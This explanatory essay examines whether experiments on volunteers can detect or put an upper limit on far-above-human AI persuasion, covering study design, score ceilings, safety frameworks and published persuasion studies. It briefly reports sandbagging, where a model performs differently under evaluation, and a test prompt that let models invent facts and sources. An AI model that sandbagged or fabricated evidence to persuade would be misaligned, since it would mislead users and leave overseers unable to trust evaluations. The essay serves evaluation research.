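# Can experiments on people measure AI persuasion far beyond human level?

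## What a persuasion experiment measures, and why evaluators want a limit

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Researchers usually measure how well AI systems persuade by having a language model discuss a disputed question with volunteers and recording how far the volunteers' opinions or choices move. Some AI companies now use such studies to judge whether a model is becoming dangerously good at influencing people. But volunteers can give only a limited range of answers, have limited time and have a right not to be harmed. It is therefore far from clear that these experiments can measure a persuader much better than any human, or show that a given model is not one.

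Persuasion in this broad sense includes both honest and dishonest means. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, whereas ordinary argument gives them reasons they can weigh and reject. A chatbot that cites real accident figures to persuade someone to support a lower speed limit is arguing. If it invents the figures, it is manipulating, because the listener still reasons but from false information. It is also manipulating if it exploits a lonely user's fear of losing its company. Many cases, such as telling a true story chosen for its power to upset, fall between the two and are hard to classify.

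### One experiment, step by step

In a hypothetical study of a common type, two thousand adults read the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre" and rate their agreement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Each then has a ten-minute typed conversation with the same language model. A computer randomly assigns half of them to a conversation in which the model is instructed to persuade them to support the charge. The other half, the control condition, chat with it about something unrelated, such as cooking. Everybody then answers the slider question again. The model is the persuader, and each participant it tries to persuade is a persuadee.

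Suppose the persuadees' average goes from 42 to 53, while the control group's goes from 42 to 44. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two final averages, 53 − 44 = 9 percentage points. The persuadees moved 11 points, but people shift a little for reasons unrelated to the persuader, such as thinking again because they were asked twice or placing the slider carelessly. Random assignment spreads these reasons evenly over both groups, so subtracting the control group's average removes their effect. Some persuadees may also move the slider out of politeness because they have guessed what the conversation was for, and the subtraction doesn't remove that effect.

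Adjusting for people's opening ratings makes the estimate more precise. Suppose final answers have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/1000), or about 1.1 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 2.2 points either way. If opening and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained spread to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points and the margin to about 1.3. A study of this size can therefore distinguish an effect of 9 points from one of 6 fairly reliably. It is less informative about whether everyone moved nine points or one person in six moved fifty-four while the rest stayed put, a difference that matters a lot to someone worried about a small number of people taking drastic action.

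To find out whether the model persuades better than people do, the researchers add a group that talks with human persuaders, called the human comparator, and compare the two effects. If the model's effect is 9 points and the humans' is 6, this shows only that the model did better than those humans, on that topic, in ten minutes of typing. Superhuman persuasion is the stronger claim that a model persuades better than the best humans under the same conditions. That claim should also include how much better, because a lead of one point and an effect five times as large would both qualify.

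A persuasion study is much harder to interpret than a mathematics test because it has no answer key. A mathematics examiner has the answers in advance or can check a proof, and can write harder problems when the solvers get too good. Nobody knows how far the best possible case for road charges would move a given person, so nobody can score a conversation as achieving 60 percent of the possible shift. A shift of 2 points may come from a weak persuader or from participants whom nothing would have moved further in ten minutes, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the number alone. The participants are both the subjects of the test and its measuring instrument, and their responses vary with the topic, the country and how the researchers recruited them. Taking part also changes them, since someone who has just heard the case for the charge cannot hear it fresh from the next model.

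The slider also doesn't distinguish argument from manipulation. It records the same nine-point shift whether the persuader used sound evidence or invented figures. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check the transcripts for accuracy or ask the persuadees what they noticed.

### Detecting an ability and bounding it

Evaluators want these studies to detect persuasive ability above the human level, by showing that it is at least a certain size, and to bound it, by showing that it is at most a certain size. A single good experiment can detect it. If a model moves people by 9 points where the best available humans manage 5, and the margins of error are small, then the ability exists, however narrow the study was. But the same experiment is no evidence that the model couldn't move people by 30 points if it had a month, knowledge of each person's private life and a subject they cared about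 more.

A persuasion experiment measures the effect under one set of conditions, including the topic, the length of contact and the instructions to the model. Safety evaluators want to know the largest effect under any conditions that somebody might realistically create. Apart from sampling error, this maximum cannot be smaller than the measured effect, but it can be larger by any amount. The experiment alone therefore cannot establish an upper limit. That also requires an argument that no realistic change in conditions would increase the effect by much.

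Testers use prompting, training and tooling to bring out a model's full ability, and these elicitation techniques keep improving. For every dangerous capability OpenAI tests, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Persuasion tests have a further limitation because they measure ability through people's responses. A tester who doubts a coding result can at least run the model again on the same problems with better tools.

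A persuasion study can fall short in several ways. The scale may give persuadees too little headroom (room for their answers to move further) to register the full effect. The dose (the length, number and intensity of the conversations) may be too small for a strong persuader to pull ahead. The human comparator may be weak, so that "better than humans" means better than untrained crowd workers with little reason to try. Poor elicitation may leave part of the model's ability unused. The researchers may measure the wrong outcome, such as opinion on a remote policy when the worry is about money, votes or violence. Some influence may also go undetected, because the persuadee doesn't notice it or because nobody measures what it affects. A ceiling problem is any feature that keeps a stronger persuader from scoring higher or from being tested at full strength. Ceiling problems mostly lower scores,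 so a positive finding still holds, but a severe one can give a superhuman persuader the same score as a merely good one. A weak comparator, by contrast, can make a model look superhuman when it is not.

### Who needs the answer

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would call for special safeguards and the levels at which those safeguards begin. Google DeepMind added manipulation on September 22, 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for it. The company uses this term for a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), dated April 17, 2026, keeps the threshold as "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". A model reaches it when it can manipulate people well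 enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as they interact with it, and when one could reasonably expect "additional expected harm at severe scale" to follow.

That wording contains no number, and an experiment can test only part of it. A slider study with a control group measures effects on beliefs, while measuring effects on behavior requires an outcome in which people do something. "Substantially" requires judgement, and the framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. Linking a persuasive effect to severe harm also requires estimating who would use the model, on how many people and for what purpose. Google measures the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, not relative to the best human persuader. A model could therefore reach the threshold without being superhuman if it were about as persuasive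 as a competent human and cheap enough to run that it could talk to millions of people. A model that beat every human debater on trivial subjects might not reach it.

Evaluators need an upper limit on a model's capabilities to conclude from a negative test that the risk is acceptable. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the critical levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the capabilities required for a severe scenario. To guard against surprises, the company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level. It also tries to give models suitable tools and computing power in its tests, since outsiders may put more effort into drawing out a capability than the company did. Both precautions work only if a stronger model gets a visibly higher score. When Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights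 risk of models resisting shutdown* covered the 2025 version, a DeepMind representative said that a new suite of evaluations "includes human participant studies".

Google calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and reserves the right to change the threshold substantially. The April 2026 revision raised the recommended security for models that reach the threshold, to protect them better from insiders and well-resourced outside groups. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant harm before it becomes severe, but not for manipulation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at the research organisation GovAI called the revision an improvement overall but said the framework still relies on internal judgement and gives outsiders little role, a criticism that has some force for a threshold without numbers.

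OpenAI went in the opposite direction. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, and graded each from low to critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review criticizing the later version, quotes the definition of the critical level for persuasion, which was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. That level is hard to test with the standard experiment, which reports an average shift in opinion. If a study found that a third of the people a model tried to persuade acted, it would show only that this model had not convinced almost everyone in that particular conversation.

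On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle the risk in three other ways: through the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave; through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and through investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on marking where AI content comes from. It also argued that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion, because the framework covers only severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

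Under those criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without frontier AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Its explanation points to severity, and speed may be another reason. Google also cites the slower pace of harm from manipulation, as a reason against the most expensive security measures. But the measurability criterion requires evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and it seems doubtful that ten-minute conversations with volunteers do so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's decision at the time.

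European rules have since brought the subject back. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models are to handle "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive cyber capability, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They have to estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, decide whether its level is acceptable and, if it is not, mitigate the risk and assess it again. Providers cannot complete this process for manipulation without some idea of how well a model could manipulate people.

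OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and a Californian law, so the framework lists harmful manipulation, which it describes as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with election interference and influence operations as examples. Its bar for severe harm is much lower, and covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines three tiers of capability. For manipulation, it gives no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and states that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations before release. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI reports that, out of caution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This rule cannot apply to manipulation while there is no tier for it. If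 OpenAI added one and persuasion tests could not set an upper limit, the rule might place every strong model in that tier.

OpenAI may still change its position. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, though the statement is about cyberattacks, containment and alignment and does not mention persuasion. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists human agency among the spec's five new organising values, and under the revised text models should help users make their own decisions. This is a standard for how a model should behave and does not establish how persuasive the model could be if someone instructed it to try.

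On July 17, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office also discussed with the code's signatories how information on the real-world use of models could complement evaluations done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. However, a developer has to decide whether to release a model before this information is available.

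## How a persuasion score runs out of range

Every score commonly used for persuaders has a maximum. An average on a 0 to 100 slider cannot exceed 100, a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and nobody can rank above first place. Whether the maximum hides differences in persuasive ability depends on how close the persuadees already are to it and whether another part of the study stops them before they reach it.

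### The end of the slider

Suppose five persuadees start at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a persuader of strength d moves each of them up by d points, but nobody can pass 100. The control group doesn't move, so the average gain is the persuasive effect. With d = 40, the three lowest persuadees gain 40 points each, the one at 70 gains 30 and the one at 90 gains 10, for an average of 32.

| Strength d | Average gain | Persuadees who end at 100 |
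|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 of 5 |
| 40 | 32 | 2 of 5 |
| 80 | 48 | 4 of 5 |
| 90 or more | 50 | 5 of 5 |

Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 raises the score by 80 percent. Doubling it from 40 to 80 raises the score by 50 percent, and doubling it again to 160 adds 4 percent. A persuader of strength 90 gets the same score as one of strength 900. If the best humans had a strength of 20, a model four times as strong would score 48 against their 18, less than three times as much, and no model could score above 50.

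In the table, each extra point of strength raises the average by the share of persuadees who are still below 100. At d = 40, three of the five are below 100, so the next point adds 0.6, and at d = 80 only one is, so it adds 0.2. The same rule holds for any group in which the persuader pushes everybody equally hard. Readers of a persuasion study can also check how many persuadees finished at the end of the scale. If few did, the slider's limit had little effect on the measured average.

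In the hypothetical study of road charges, the control group finished at an average of 44, so a persuader who moved everybody to 100 would have scored 56. The model scored 9, about a sixth of that. With effects of this size, the slider is probably not the main ceiling problem, and it could measure a persuader several times as strong. Persuadees also had headroom left in the 2026 contest between AI systems and human experts. But an average can hide a lack of headroom. If half the people in a study are near 0 and half are near 85, the second half can move up only about 15 points, even though the average is below the midpoint of the scale.

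Statisticians call data of this kind censored. For a persuadee who answers 100, the researcher knows only that the underlying agreement is 100 or more. Suppose underlying agreement follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the slider records everything above 100 as 100. The average on the slider is then

average = μ·Φ(z) + 100·(1 − Φ(z)) − σ·φ(z), where z = (100 − μ)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. On a topic that is already popular, the control group might have an underlying mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 25. Persuaders who raise the underlying mean by 10, 20 and 40 points would then score 8.4, 15.6 and 25.6. The score always understates the effect, and it does so by more for stronger persuaders. The spread of answers also shrinks, from 25 points to about 11 for the strongest of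 these persuaders, so the margin of error narrows as the score becomes less informative about strength.

In 2021, Liu and Wang reviewed how social and behavioral scientists handle such data and found that most treated scores at the limit as true values, while some discarded them. Discarding them can be worse. In the example with d = 40, the three remaining persuadees finish at an average of 70, against 50 for the control group, so the effect appears to be 20 points, lower than even the uncorrected score of 32.

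The usual statistical remedy is the tobit, a regression model that the economist James Tobin proposed in 1958 for data that pile up at a limit. It treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more" and uses the distribution of answers below 100 to estimate how far the others would have gone. It works well when a modest share of people are at the limit and underlying opinions roughly follow a bell curve. A cruder remedy is to compare medians, since the middle person's answer shows the full shift until half the group has reached the limit. In the five-person example, the median measures the shift correctly up to d = 50.

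Neither remedy helps when nearly everybody is at 100. If all five persuadees finish there, the data fit a strength of 90 and a strength of 900 equally well, so the analyst can conclude only that the persuader's strength was at least 90. The study would still detect an extraordinary ability, but it would not put an upper limit on it.

A liquid too hot for a thermometer to measure still has a temperature, but it isn't obvious what an agreement of 130 would mean on a scale that ends at 100. Someone who already scores 100 can still become more certain, more willing to give money to the cause, or harder to persuade back. These are different outcomes, so a researcher who cares about them has to measure them separately.

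Adding range before a study is often easier than repairing the data afterwards. Researchers can use a more demanding statement, such as a ban on private cars in the centre instead of a charge, so that fewer people start near the top. They can recruit only people who disagree at the outset. Or they can have the persuader argue towards whichever end of the scale is further from each person's starting point. For the five persuadees above, this last option raises the average headroom from 50 points to 74. It also slightly changes what the study measures, because talking a supporter out of a policy may not take the same skill as talking an opponent into it.

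### Dividing by the people still open to persuasion

Economists who study advertising and election campaigns met the same problem with yes-or-no outcomes. A campaign that raises turnout from 80 to 81 percent has had fewer people left to convince than one that starts from 30 percent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, surveyed field studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors, and wherever possible they converted the results into a persuasion rate. The rate estimates what percentage of people change their behavior, among those who receive a message and would not have acted anyway:

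f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

In this formula, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action being measured, such as voting. The terms eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message. The term y0 is the share who would have acted with no message, and researchers who cannot observe it usually substitute yC.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the formula with a hypothetical mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway, then f = 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent. The mailing convinced half of the people it could have convinced, although the raw difference looks negligible. In an experiment published in 1926, the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent voters a card reminding them to register. Registration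 was 42 percent among those who got the card and 33 percent among those who didn't, a gain of 9 points out of a possible 67, which gives a persuasion rate of 13.4 percent.

In a chat experiment, everybody in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, so the formula reduces to (yT − yC)/(1 − yC). If 40 percent of the control group and 70 percent of the treatment group sign a petition, the persuasion rate is 30/60, or 50 percent. If 80 percent of the control group and 90 percent of the treatment group sign a more popular petition, the raw difference falls to 10 points, but the persuasion rate is still 50 percent. The persuasion rate is therefore better than the raw difference for comparing persuaders across topics where different shares of people would agree without being persuaded.

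This division doesn't remove the limit. When every persuadee signs, the first petition gives 60/60 and the second 20/20, and the rate stays at 100 percent for any stronger persuader. One can do the same for a slider by dividing the average gain by the average headroom. For the five persuadees, whose headroom averages 50 points, strengths of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 90 close 20, 36, 64, 96 and 100 percent of it. This changes the units but leaves the compression exactly as it was.

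Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. Suppose a study has 1,000 persuadees and 1,000 controls, and the persuader has little effect. If half the controls sign, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, and dividing by 0.5 makes it about 9 points on the persuasion rate. If 95 percent of the controls sign, the margin on the difference is only 1.9 points, but dividing by 0.05 makes it 38. A study on a popular cause might therefore fail to distinguish a persuader who wins over nobody from one who wins over a third of the holdouts.

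The rate is also hard to interpret. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines a causal persuasion rate, the probability that a person acts with the message given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual measure generally fails to estimate this and often overstates it. One reason is that the usual measure uses the control group's rate of action, yC, in place of the rate without the message, y0. If some of the control group also saw the message, they are more willing to act than they would have been otherwise, and the formula divides by too small a number. A chat experiment avoids this problem but can understate the rate instead. Suppose 40 of 100 people would have signed anyway, and the persuader wins over 36 of the other 60 but annoys 6 of the 40 into refusing. Seventy people sign, so the usual formula gives 50 percent, although the persuader convinced 60 percent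 of those who would not have signed otherwise. An aggressive persuader who converts many people but repels many others could therefore get a mediocre score.

### Percentiles against human writers

To test whether a model is superhuman, evaluators can also score it directly against people. OpenAI did so with a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons, for example that guests should take off their shoes, and others try to change the user's mind. The user awards a "delta" to a reply that succeeds.

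OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI turned this into an evaluation. It collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 gradings, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply was graded higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored roughly 80 to 90. OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th percentile and concluded that no model had reached it.

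The evaluators graded how persuasive a reply seemed to them. They hadn't written the original posts, and nobody measured whether a reply changed anyone's opinion. So the test doesn't measure a persuasive effect against a control condition, which is the central feature of the standard experiment. This would be a weakness even if the scale had no upper limit.

The percentile compresses large leads. Suppose the quality of human and model replies follows bell curves of equal width, with the model's average k standard deviations above the human average. With perfect grading, the model wins a random comparison with probability Φ(k/√2). A lead of one standard deviation gives 76 percent, two gives 92, three gives 98.3 and four gives 99.8. OpenAI's bar of 95 corresponds to a lead of about 2.3, so all larger leads fall within the last five percentiles. In 3,000 independent comparisons, a model with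 a lead of five standard deviations would lose less than once on average, so evaluators could not distinguish it from any stronger model. Careless grading makes this worse. If evaluators decided 4 percent of comparisons at random, even a perfect persuader would lose about 2 percent of all comparisons.

Grades from 1 to 5 may have set an even lower limit. Under the system card's definition, a model whose every reply earned a 5 would beat only the human replies that earned a 4 or less. If one human reply in ten earned a 5, the model could not score above the 90th percentile, so it could never qualify as superhuman, however good it was. Counting a tie as half a win would raise the maximum to the 95th percentile, but a superhuman model has to score above that. If the baseline consisted of replies chosen for being persuasive, 5s cannot have been very rare among them. This kind of ceiling would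 bunch four models between 80 and 90, but so would similar ability, and the percentile alone does not settle which it was.

Comparing models with each other extends the range of the score, as in chess ratings, because the opponents improve too. If one model beats human writers in 90 percent of comparisons and a newer model beats that one in 90 percent, the usual rating formula multiplies the odds, 9 to 1 times 9 to 1, and predicts that the newer model would beat humans 81 times out of 82. OpenAI ran such a comparison with short political messages for social media, in which readers preferred a version of o1 without safety training to GPT-4o 47.1 percent of the time. Scores from a chain of these comparisons have no maximum, but they measure preferences between texts. Readers could keep preferring each new model's messages long after those messages had stopped changing opinions more than the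 older ones did.

OpenAI rated o1 medium risk for persuasion, partly because of its result on the Reddit test. The rating mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release only models it rated medium or lower after safeguards. "Medium" meant content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" meant the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. A percentile could show that a model was more persuasive than typical writers, but not that it had reached either of the higher levels. The Reddit replies came from ordinary users and include no country-wide change agent to compare a model with, and beating every reply would not show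 that a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* again rated persuasion medium. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, the test lost its role in these release decisions. The new framework created "research categories" for capabilities that need further work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Persuasion seems to fit that description, but OpenAI did not include it. Mowshowitz objected specifically to this omission. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

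### What a flat curve can mean

Suppose five successive models, each clearly better than the last at other tasks, all have a persuasive effect of about 10 points. Researchers have found roughly this kind of levelling-off for single written messages. The newer models may be no better at persuading. People may move at most about 10 points on such questions, whatever the argument. Or the study may have prevented the better models from having a larger effect, for instance by allowing only ten minutes. An evaluator would worry much less in the second case than in the third, but the curve looks the same in both.

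A good deal of evidence suggests that people are hard to persuade. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement shifted a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, a little over 1 percent of the scale's range. The effects were small regardless of whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. In the book manuscript *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) claims more generally that persuasive information shifts people's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. If this is right, a persuader cannot gain much by searching for a group that is unusually easy to convince.

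Older research points the same way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two studies, published in 1944 and 1954, that followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most ended up more convinced of what they had believed at the start. The idea that mass communication has "minimal effects" then dominated the field for decades. Advertising experiments were not much more encouraging. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, and the company cut its spending in most markets.

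Sceptics of superhuman persuasion also argue that the best humans are already close to the limit of the skill, so a far more intelligent persuader would gain little. In chess, a better player can keep finding better moves because the rules are fixed and feedback is clear. Persuaders instead face distracted people who have their own interests and resist when they notice pressure. Famous politicians often succeed once, in circumstances that suit them, and don't repeat that success elsewhere. Beyond basic competence, a salesperson's results may depend mostly on finding willing customers and making many attempts.

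Coppock, Hill and Vavreck compared advertisements that human professionals had made about candidates nearly every viewer already knew. Each advertisement gave every viewer the same message. The results are strong evidence that no simple change of tone or target makes such advertisements powerful, but much weaker evidence about private conversations, in which the persuader can ask what someone believes and answer their objections.

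DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which the channel mattered a great deal. In New Haven in 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green assigned 29,380 voters to receive the same encouragement to vote, some by post and some from a canvasser at the door. The visits had a persuasion rate of about 16 percent and the mailings 1 percent. Somebody who had tested only mailings, and found that better-written cards did no better, could easily have concluded that non-voters were immovable, when the limit came from using the post. Turnout in a local election is probably easier to change than a vote for president or a moral conviction, so the gap may not be as large in other cases, but researchers who test only one channel could still make the same mistake.

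People who expect a high limit on persuasion point to advantages that mass advertisements lack. A model could read much of what a person has written and choose the reasons that matter to them. It could also find and exploit conflicts among their preferences, and it could do this in millions of private conversations at once while coordinating what it tells different people. Some humans, such as Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate, seem to have been far more persuasive than their colleagues. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they are not measurements. Much of the argument also concerns how many people a model could reach rather than how far it could move each of them.

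A well-designed study can narrow down the explanations for a flat curve. If few persuadees finish at 100, the end of the slider is not responsible. If the same model moves people further in an hour than in ten minutes, they hadn't reached their limit after ten. If newer models persuade people more than older ones do on unfamiliar topics but not on familiar ones, the models differ and the familiar topics masked the difference. Evaluators also have to consider whether the model performed below its ability, which would flatten the curve even if neither the people nor the scale had reached a limit. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions, among the problems it is still researching.

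Laboratories that test blood or water can check their instruments more directly, by running a sample known to contain a high concentration of the substance they measure. Persuasion researchers can do this only partly. They can include an excellent human persuader, or offer participants money to show that the outcome can change at all (though DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude payment from their definition of persuasion). But nobody has a persuader already known to be far above human level to test whether a study would detect one. Until somebody does, a curve that flattens near human level could reflect a limit on how far people can be persuaded or a limit of the method.

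### Effects too rare to show in an average

An average can also hide a large effect on very few people. If a conversation moves one person in 2,000 from 0 to 100 and changes no one else's score, the average rises by only 0.05 points. The road-charge study had a margin of error of 1.3 points after adjustment, so even an average rise 26 times as large would have been barely distinguishable from noise.

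Researchers can look for the rare event directly by counting how many persuadees do something specific and alarming, such as agreeing to hand over their savings. If none of them does, researchers can still calculate an upper limit on the rate. If each conversation has a probability p of producing the event, the probability that none of n independent conversations produces it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n. The true rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

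For a large persuasion study with 6,000 conversations and no such event, the upper limit on the event's rate is 0.05 percent. That is low for most purposes, but for a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users it amounts to 600,000 people. To bring the figure down to 1,000 people, researchers would need 3.6 million conversations without an event. If one event did occur among the 6,000 conversations, the upper limit would rise to about 0.08 percent, or roughly 950,000 users.

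Even the rule-of-three limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the event never happens without persuasion. In every survey, some people drag the slider to the wrong end or change their answer wildly for no visible reason. Suppose 1 percent of the control group shifts by 60 points or more in this way. Among 6,000 controls, that is about 60 people. This count varies by chance, so the persuaded group would need about 21 extra cases before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Those extra cases correspond to a rate of about 0.36 percent, seven times the rule-of-three limit. Rare effects are therefore easiest to study with outcomes that people almost never produce by accident.

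The rule also applies only to the conditions of the study. Ten conversations with the same person don't count as ten independent trials, since somebody who resists once is likely to resist again. The volunteers must resemble the eventual users, and a study that screens out people in a mental health crisis leaves out the people most likely to be at risk. Researchers can count only the events that happen while they are still watching. An upper limit of 0.05 percent for ten minutes of typing with an ordinary model doesn't rule out a much higher rate over six months, or with a model trained to exploit its users.

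Sixty conversations could be enough to detect a persuader who succeeds with nearly everybody, while ruling out one who succeeds with one person in a million would take about three million conversations. If all 60 persuadees act against their interest, the rule of three, applied to failures, puts the failure rate below 5 percent. That would come close to OpenAI's old description of a critical model, at least for those volunteers and that action.

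## Experiments that vary the model, its training and its instructions

Most of the evidence that persuasion levels off as models improve comes from experiments in which people read one short text. Persuasion scores rose again when researchers let the models hold conversations, trained them to persuade and gave them better instructions. None of these experiments establishes how persuasive a model could become, but together they help explain the early plateau.

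### Single written messages

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, compared five of the company's Claude models with human writers. The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, and wrote two opposing claims about each. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and the models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The researchers scored persuasiveness as the average change in support.

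Newer models scored higher than older ones, among both small and large models. The human arguments scored highest on average, but the difference between them and those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model had reached the level of skilled humans, because the writers were not experts, as Anthropic acknowledged. Most readers changed their rating by one step or not at all, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their first answer. Because the steps were so coarse, a good argument and a brilliant one could easily produce the same rating.

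Anthropic averaged each model's score over four prompts (the instructions a user gives a model). The prompt that worked best overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Someone trying to persuade people would use only the best prompt, so the model may be more persuasive than the human writers despite the near-tie. However, the human score was also an average over good and bad writers.

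The control condition was unusual too. Readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers, which shows they weren't answering at random. But this control didn't measure how much people's answers on an unfamiliar topic change just from being asked twice, so part of the measured change may not be persuasion. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since any such drift would affect the results for all of them.

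*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how size affects persuasion in 24 models. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. It ranged from 70 million to 72 billion in 22 of the models, and the researchers assumed 300 billion for the other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers had not disclosed it. They gave the 22 models the same brief training in following instructions, so that size would be the main difference between them. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues. Then 25,982 American adults read a message from a model, a message from a human or nothing, and answered questions about the issue. The researchers chose issues on which opinions were moderate enough to move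 in either direction, so the limits of the response scale don't explain the results.

A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. No model did significantly better than the human messages, which had already worked well in earlier research. The curve the team had planned to fit was logarithmic:

effect = a + 1.26 × ln(N)

Here N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or 0.9 points, whether it goes from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion, so each added parameter contributes less as models grow. But developers enlarge their models by multiples, and a logarithm has no maximum. On this curve, persuasion would keep rising by 2.9 points with every tenfold increase in size.

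The case for an actual ceiling depends on another curve the team tried afterwards, the log-logistic, which is S-shaped and flattens towards a maximum. It predicts that a model of 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model of 300 billion, and that a model of 30 trillion would gain 1.25. A power law, which never flattens completely, would allow a gain of as much as 5 points. The log-logistic fitted best by most measures, but not by much. When the team left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic, 1.47 for the logarithm and 1.51 for the power law. Only two models had more than 72 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies knew how large those two were, so the data give little support for a forecast about models ten or a hundred times larger.

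To find out why larger models did better, the team gave each message one point for being readable, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the right side. The team estimated that models averaging 2 or less persuaded nobody, and that persuasion rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. After the team adjusted for this task-completion score, model size no longer made a significant difference. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored all three points, so if task completion explains the advantage of larger models, even larger ones can gain little more from it.

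However, three points mean only that a message is competent. The measure can't separate an adequate essay from an excellent one, so it has a ceiling problem of its own. The measure helps to explain why a model that wanders off the subject persuades less than one that doesn't, but it can't show that nothing beyond competence matters. The team also checked length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language, none of which predicted persuasion. They didn't check the number of factual claims, which mattered a great deal in later experiments.

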